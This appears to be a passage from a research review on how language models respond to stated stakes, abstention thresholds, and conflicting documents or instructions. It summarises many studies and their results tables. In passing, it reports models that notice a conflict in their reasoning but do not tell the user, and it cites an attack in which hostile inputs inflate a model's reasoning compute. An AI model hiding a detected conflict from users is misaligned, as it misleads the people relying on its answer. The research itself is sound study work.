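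The researchers also trained the models on examples that kept the original probability and gave the decision it implied. After training on short answers, the shift in probabilities fell to between 2 and 12 points. Training on written calculations improved decisions the most, and the three more capable models then got fewer than 2% of them wrong when the costs appeared in a familiar form. When payoffs were described in a way that was absent from training, such as insurance or betting, three of the six models did worse than they had before training when told to write out the calculation.

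In another test, Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both costs in the prompt with an irrelevant detail, such as how many minutes the support would take. The right response was to name the missing cost and make no decision. With short answers, the untrained models correctly identified what information was present in only 11% to 43% of cases. Training raised this to between 85% and 99.7%. But the models trained for this task were worse at making decisions when both costs were present, so the researchers combined two models. One checked for missing costs and passed complete problems to another that was good at the calculation. This gave the best overall accuracy for five of the six models.

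Outside a test, people usually don't state the penalty for a mistake. A parent who asks whether two medicines are safe together won't say how bad a wrong answer would be. The model has to judge the stakes from the question, or the developer has to supply them. None of these experiments tests how well models judge the stakes for themselves.

### Training the model or filtering its answers

A developer could train a model to follow stated thresholds. Moon did this with OLMo 3 7B, using training examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. After training on four thresholds, the model did answer more questions at lower thresholds, with 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" at the 0.75 threshold made it answer 93% of questions instead of 5%. A developer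 who tested the model and later shortened its replies for a phone app could therefore remove nearly all of its caution without noticing.

Terven and colleagues compared training a model to abstain with training a separate selector to decide which of its answers to release. They used Qwen3-14B with its extended thinking turned off. They trained the model to abstain through reinforcement learning, in which it gave eight responses to each question and learned from how each one scored relative to the others. With a threshold of *τ*, a right answer earned 1 − *τ*, a wrong one lost *τ*, and abstaining earned nothing.

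A weakness of this method is that the model can learn from the threshold only when some of the eight responses abstain. If all eight are answers, the rule subtracts the same *τ* from every score, so a right answer beats a wrong one by exactly 1 point whether *τ* is 0.65 or 0.95. Before training, the model answered 79% of test questions, so groups with no abstentions may have been common.

These are the results on a set of trivia questions, averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, neither of which appeared in the model's training:

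| Method | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Reinforcement learning, best of four versions | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 |
| Filter using the original model's confidence | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 |

Reinforcement learning made the model much more cautious but not very sensitive to the stakes. In the best version, raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered the share of questions answered by only 2 percentage points. That share fell by about the same amount in a version whose training reward used a fixed threshold whatever the prompt said. The selector answered more questions than the filter and made fewer mistakes. It was also much quicker to train, though the methods didn't get equal training time.

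An advantage of a threshold outside the model is that raising it can never make the system answer more questions. Moon compared such a threshold with the models' own decisions, averaging over the 12 small models. The threshold used the probability that each model gave to its answer being "True", adjusted on questions with known answers.

| Who decides | Answered at 0.5 | Answered at 0.75 | Answered at 0.9 |
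|---|---|---|---|
| The model, told the rule | 76% | 80% | 81% |
| The model, also offered "I abstain" | 7% | 9% | 8% |
| A threshold outside the model | 46% | 17% | 4% |

Only the outside threshold responded properly to the stakes. It scored clearly better than the "I abstain" prompt at 0.5, but the difference at 0.75 was too small to be sure of. At 0.9 it did barely better than never answering, because a strict threshold can't increase the number of correct answers the model is confident in.

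The outside rule can also use whichever measure of confidence is most accurate, a choice the developer doesn't have when the model decides for itself. In *Causal Evidence*, stated confidence influenced whether the model abstained in all four models tested, even though output probabilities were better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

But an outside threshold must be tuned on questions similar to those it will be used on. When Moon tuned the rule on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another that included many obscure subjects, the model answered 29% of them at a threshold of 0.75 and scored worse than if it had never answered. The selector trained by Terven and colleagues had the same problem on a second set of questions, where it beat the filter but still scored slightly below zero. High stakes make this worse, because a small error in the estimated probability matters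 more when the threshold is 99% than when it is 50%.

Training may still have a role at high stakes. Moon cites Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), who found that a single model responded only weakly when told the penalty. They also found that separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better than an outside threshold when penalties were high. A company could perhaps train one model for casual questions and another for medical ones, but it would then need a reliable way to recognise the medical questions.

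### Do stated stakes lengthen the reasoning?

No one appears to have published a measurement of whether stating a penalty makes a reasoning model think longer. In the exams set by Fan and colleagues, models used hardly any more tokens on questions that were worth more, but the exams did not penalize wrong answers.

Moon provides a small hint from OLMo 3 Think, a reasoning model that answered 100 questions with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Moon counted a trace that ran out of tokens as an abstention, so the total mixes two kinds of result:

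| | No rule | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished traces | 18 | 17 | 22 |
| Other abstentions | 3 | 18 | 16 |
| Total | 21 | 35 | 38 |

Stating the rule made the model decline more questions, but raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.9 did not. The whole increase at 0.9 came from traces that reached the length limit unfinished. Perhaps the model thought for longer when the stakes were higher, but a difference of five traces in 100 could easily be chance. Counting unfinished traces would also miss any that grew longer without reaching the limit. At the two thresholds, a version of the same model without a reasoning trace abstained on more of the same questions (69 and 73) and lost fewer points.

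Researchers could easily test this directly by giving a reasoning model the same questions with different penalties, and recording the length of each trace and whether the answer was right. They would need a version of the prompt that mentions a penalty without giving its size, because Moon's results show how much wording alone can change a model's behaviour. They should also run the test with and without the option to abstain, because even an ideal model that could abstain freely wouldn't always think longer as the penalty rose.

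## Conflicting documents and instructions

A parent might ask a model about a dose and paste in two pages, one of which gives twice the dose of the other. The model can think longer in response to the disagreement only if it detects it, and the extra thinking is worthwhile only if it improves the response. Researchers have studied whether models detect such conflicts much more than whether thinking longer about them helps.

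### Do models notice?

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, gave five leading models documents that contradicted what the models already knew. They began with exam questions in psychology, economics and health that all five models could answer reliably without help. Another language model then wrote a convincing document supporting a wrong answer to each question. The researchers also used two existing collections of misleading documents.

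Every prompt in a multiple-choice test contained a conflict, but only about a third of responses pointed it out. Models usually chose the document's answer, except in one of the existing collections, where the false claims were easier to spot. All five models were more likely to keep the right answer when they pointed out the conflict.

Some models noted the conflict in their reasoning without telling the user. Gemini and the two open models, from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, mentioned it much more often in the trace than in the answer, while Claude did the opposite. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found a similar gap for other influences on a model's answer. That gap was about as common in short traces as in long ones.

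Luo and colleagues also embedded the documents in realistic requests with either low stakes, such as a post on a personal blog, or high stakes, such as an official leaflet. The models were about as likely to point out the conflict in both cases. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were less likely to carry out the high-stakes requests, but the other three models behaved much the same whether the stakes were low or high.

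Plausibility mattered far more. Models flagged nearly all of the least believable documents but only about a quarter of the most believable ones. If a developer raised the stopping threshold whenever the model detected a conflict, most of the extra reasoning would go to obvious falsehoods, and the model would deliberate no longer than before on the subtle ones it missed.

Models also often fail to mention conflicts between instructions, even when they can detect them. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on requests with incompatible requirements, such as an email of exactly five sentences that must also contain at least ten. When asked whether a request contained a conflict, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 87.3% on a measure that penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms. Always answering "yes" would have scored about 66%. But when given requests with one or two conflicts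 and not asked about them, it told the user about them only 45% of the time. GPT-4o answered without mentioning them in 97.5% of cases.

### Conflict in the input and conflict in the reasoning

A disagreement in the prompt doesn't always affect the reasoning. If a caption describes a bus as red and the photograph shows a blue one, a model counting the passengers may never use the colour. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, call a disagreement within the input, or between the input and what the model learned in training, an objective conflict. An objective conflict becomes an effective conflict when the model relies on incompatible facts at some step of its reasoning.

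The researchers collected about 7,500 traces from three models that reason about images and text. Every input contained an objective conflict, and an automated check found an effective conflict in 78% to 90% of the traces, depending on the model. The conflict was usually confined to a few passages, which made up 4% to 8% of the tokens on average.

Tang and colleagues also trained a probe to detect these passages from the models' internal states. In one test, it caught about 53% of the conflict tokens and wrongly flagged about 11% of the others. If 5% of a trace's tokens involve conflict, about four in five flagged tokens would be false positives, so software shouldn't extend the reasoning every time the probe flags a token. Combining the signals across a whole trace worked much better for identifying the type of conflict, but every input in that test contained a conflict, so the test doesn't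 show how often the method would find one where there was none.

Even a model that registers a conflict internally may fail to resolve it. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the internal states of two open models showed signs of conflict between supplied documents. They also tested seven models on multi-step inference problems with conflicting premises. The best, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, got 44.3% right. When summarizing, models tended to rely too heavily on the first document.

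### Do models think longer?

People appear to raise their thresholds when two responses compete. To test whether conflict makes a reasoning model think longer, researchers would need to compare its traces for the same question with and without conflicting sources. None of the measurements below comes from such a comparison.

Tang and colleagues reported that trace length varied widely with the type of conflict. One model averaged 1,769 tokens when the image and text disagreed, but only 239 when the text contradicted what it had learned in training. The questions also differed between conflict types, and the study had no conflict-free group for comparison.

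In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave eight models a document with a false answer to a factual question. The prompts differed in how they presented the document, and in 71 cases a model accepted the false answer under one prompt and rejected it under another. The written reasoning in these cases averaged 185 tokens, compared with 179 when the model's decision stayed the same, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

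The content of the reasoning barely changed either. Asked about Tsutomu Seki, whom the document described as a politician, Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice recalled that he was a Japanese astronomer who had discovered a comet and taught guitar, but it accepted the document's claim once and rejected it once. Every prompt contained a conflict, so the study can't show whether conflict lengthens reasoning. It does suggest that reasoning length reveals little about whether the document changed the model's answer.

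The nearest evidence that conflict lengthens reasoning comes from questions with missing information. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) found that reasoning models used two to four times as many tokens when a question lacked a necessary fact. They often noticed the gap early, then kept rereading the question and guessing what the user meant. The extra tokens didn't help them identify the problem. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes similar cases, where models recognised that a question was unanswerable but kept reasoning until they ran out of tokens. These models are now old, and a missing fact differs from two sources that disagree, though both can leave a model without a clear point at which to stop.

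Models could also produce longer traces on conflicting queries because those queries are harder. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B averaged 41 tokens on trivia questions when it could recall the answer and 174 when it couldn't. But the extra text in the prompt may shorten traces. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that adding irrelevant material made models reason for less time about the same problems, even though they dismissed the material in a few words. A contradictory document might therefore affect trace length in both directions, since it can make the question harder and also lengthens the prompt.

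A fair comparison would use two documents of the same length and style, one supporting the right answer and one contradicting it. It would then compare questions on which the model was equally confident, to separate the effect of conflict from that of difficulty. Luo and colleagues' documents would suit this well because they include both kinds for each question.

### When the model starts from an old conclusion

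The clearest evidence about the benefit of further thought comes from Li, Shi and Li's *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026), a study of what happens when the evidence changes after a model has finished reasoning. For example, they edited a passage to give the comedian Jimmy Fallon a different birthplace, and a model wrote a reasoning trace that ended with the false answer. They then restored the original passage and had the model answer with both the passage and the old trace available. They also did the reverse, switching from the original passage to the edited one.

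The model answered in one of two ways. In the first, the researchers put the old trace back into the model's own thinking, closed it, and let the model continue straight to the answer. In the second, they made a separate call with thinking switched off, and supplied the trace as part of the user's message, followed by the current passage. The questions came from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two sets that require combining facts from several passages. The table gives the share of answers that followed the current evidence:

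| Model | HotpotQA: continuing | HotpotQA: separate call | MuSiQue: continuing | MuSiQue: separate call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24.0% | 78.0% | 11.8% | 62.1% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 13.6% | 74.2% | 9.5% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.1% | 60.1% | 10.7% | 40.7% |

Both cases used the same model, trace and evidence, and neither allowed further reasoning, so the large gains came from changing how the model received the material. For Gemma and Qwen, most of the gain came from putting the evidence after the trace. When the trace and evidence agreed, the separate call lowered accuracy by at most 1.9 percentage points.

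The researchers also tried two ways of correcting Qwen3-14B on HotpotQA. In one, they kept the old trace in the model's thinking and told the model to check it against the evidence. In the other, the model reasoned again from the current evidence and saw the old trace only as notes that might be wrong.

| Method | Followed the current evidence | Followed the old trace | Tokens, including the old trace |
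|---|---|---|---|
| Continue to the answer | 14.1% | 72.2% | 76.8 |
| Instruction to check | 12.9% | 73.6% | 77.0 |
| Reason afresh | 86.6% | 4.4% | 145.4 |

Telling the model to check added almost no text, so it probably didn't check. Having it reason from scratch roughly doubled the number of tokens and corrected most of the errors. More thought can therefore help a great deal with a conflict, as long as the model returns to the evidence instead of building on its old conclusion.

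The old traces averaged only 68 tokens, and the study didn't test a long continuation of one. There is reason to doubt that it would help, because He and colleagues found in their work on belief changes that models tend to become more confident in their initial leaning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes how GPT-OSS-20B began a factual question unsure, then repeated a wrong answer, added invented details and grew more confident. If new evidence arrives mid-task, raising the stopping threshold on the existing trace could give the model more time to justify an outdated answer.

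Models also have trouble when the old and new facts are both in the prompt from the start. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), a model with the full history of a set of facts got 11 of 74 questions right when an older statement conflicted with the latest one, and all 26 when there was no such conflict. But the 74 questions were also harder without the history, when the model got none of them right and 19 of the 26, so the updated facts probably contradicted its training as well. Still, a simple rule to use the latest statement might help more here than a longer trace.

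Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, trained four models to reason in steps: assess each document in turn, name the type of disagreement, and then answer or refuse. On a 0-to-1 measure of how well the models refused when the documents couldn't support an answer, the untrained models scored at most 0.429 and the trained ones at least 0.826. The researchers also trained two of the models on the final answers alone. With the shortest prompt, these versions did worse on every measure than the ones trained to reason in steps, though their outputs were only about a tenth as long.

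However, the longer reasoning didn't consistently help models find the right answer when there was one. The trained models found it more often than the untrained models in 7 of 12 comparisons, about what chance would produce. They improved mainly at deciding whether to answer.

### Conflicts that thought can't settle

Some conflicts have no right answer for the model to find. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a test from such cases in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, using the kind of records an AI assistant might keep about a person. For example, the records might show that Greg likes to get work updates in person in one job and by detailed text in another. If someone asks for the fastest way to reach him without saying which job he is doing now, the assistant can't tell from the records which answer is right.

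The test has 541 cases of three kinds. In some, like Greg's, the right choice depends on unstated context. In others, a habit keeps changing, as when someone repeatedly adopts and abandons a sleep schedule. In the rest, sources disagree and it is unclear which has authority. An insurance company's written policy might require one set of documents, while an employee has promised an exception over the phone.

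Two other models scored each response out of 20, and all five models tested averaged below 15. They were much better at recognising the conflict than at expressing suitable uncertainty or asking for the missing fact. The changing habits were hardest for the models, which described the history accurately but then often recommended a fixed plan as if the latest phase would last.

Once the model has understood the records in a case like Greg's, more thought has no value because it can't reveal which job he is doing. Suppose the two answers are equally likely, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *C*, and asking a question first loses 1 point for the delay. Guessing has an expected score of 0.5 − 0.5*C* and asking scores 0, so the model should ask whenever *C* is greater than 1. Higher stakes make asking more worthwhile, but they don't justify a longer trace.

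### Choosing a response to the conflict

Prompting a model to ask about conflicts can also make it ask needless questions. He, Zhang and colleagues tried a prompt that told models to look for conflicting instructions and ask the user to resolve them. GPT-4o then asked for clarification on about 96% of requests with a conflict, up from 1%, but also on about 40% of requests without one. If one request in 20 contains a conflict, the prompt adds about eight needless questions for every useful one, so it is worth using only if silently mishandling a conflict is at least eight times as bad as asking a needless question. Mishandling a conflict is probably that harmful in medical instructions but not in most emails.

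An assistant can often report the disagreement instead of asking about it. It could say that Greg prefers a visit in one job and a text in the other, and let the user pick. It could point out that the two pages about a child's medicine give different doses, and tell the parent to check with a pharmacist before giving either. A model can do this as soon as it detects the conflict, even if it can't determine which page is right.

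When a reliable source exists, finding it may be quicker than further thought. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) tested a method that searches for documents only when the model seems uncertain. Reasoning traces with this method averaged 9,489 tokens, compared with 11,284 for a method that searched after every sentence. Failed searches made the reasoning about 8% longer. The study wasn't about conflicting sources, and a new document can settle a conflict or add to it.

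Yang, Xu and colleagues combined several of these responses in a two-stage method. The model first chooses among committing to an answer, giving an answer for each possibility, asking, verifying, deferring the decision, and suggesting a trial the user can easily reverse. It then writes a reply that follows the choice. Its instructions are to take the least cautious action the evidence justifies, and to be more cautious when a mistake would do more harm.

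All three models tested with this method matched their recommendations to the evidence better, though one improved little overall because its replies left out more of the relevant information. The scoring rewards the behaviour the method prescribes, so some improvement was likely. The reversible trial is a useful addition because it lowers the stakes. Someone unsure which sleep schedule will suit them can try one for a week, and a poor choice then means only a few bad nights.

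A developer who lets a model think longer when its documents or instructions conflict also needs to cap its thinking time, because *SMTrap* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows that hostile inputs can greatly increase the computation a model uses for reasoning.
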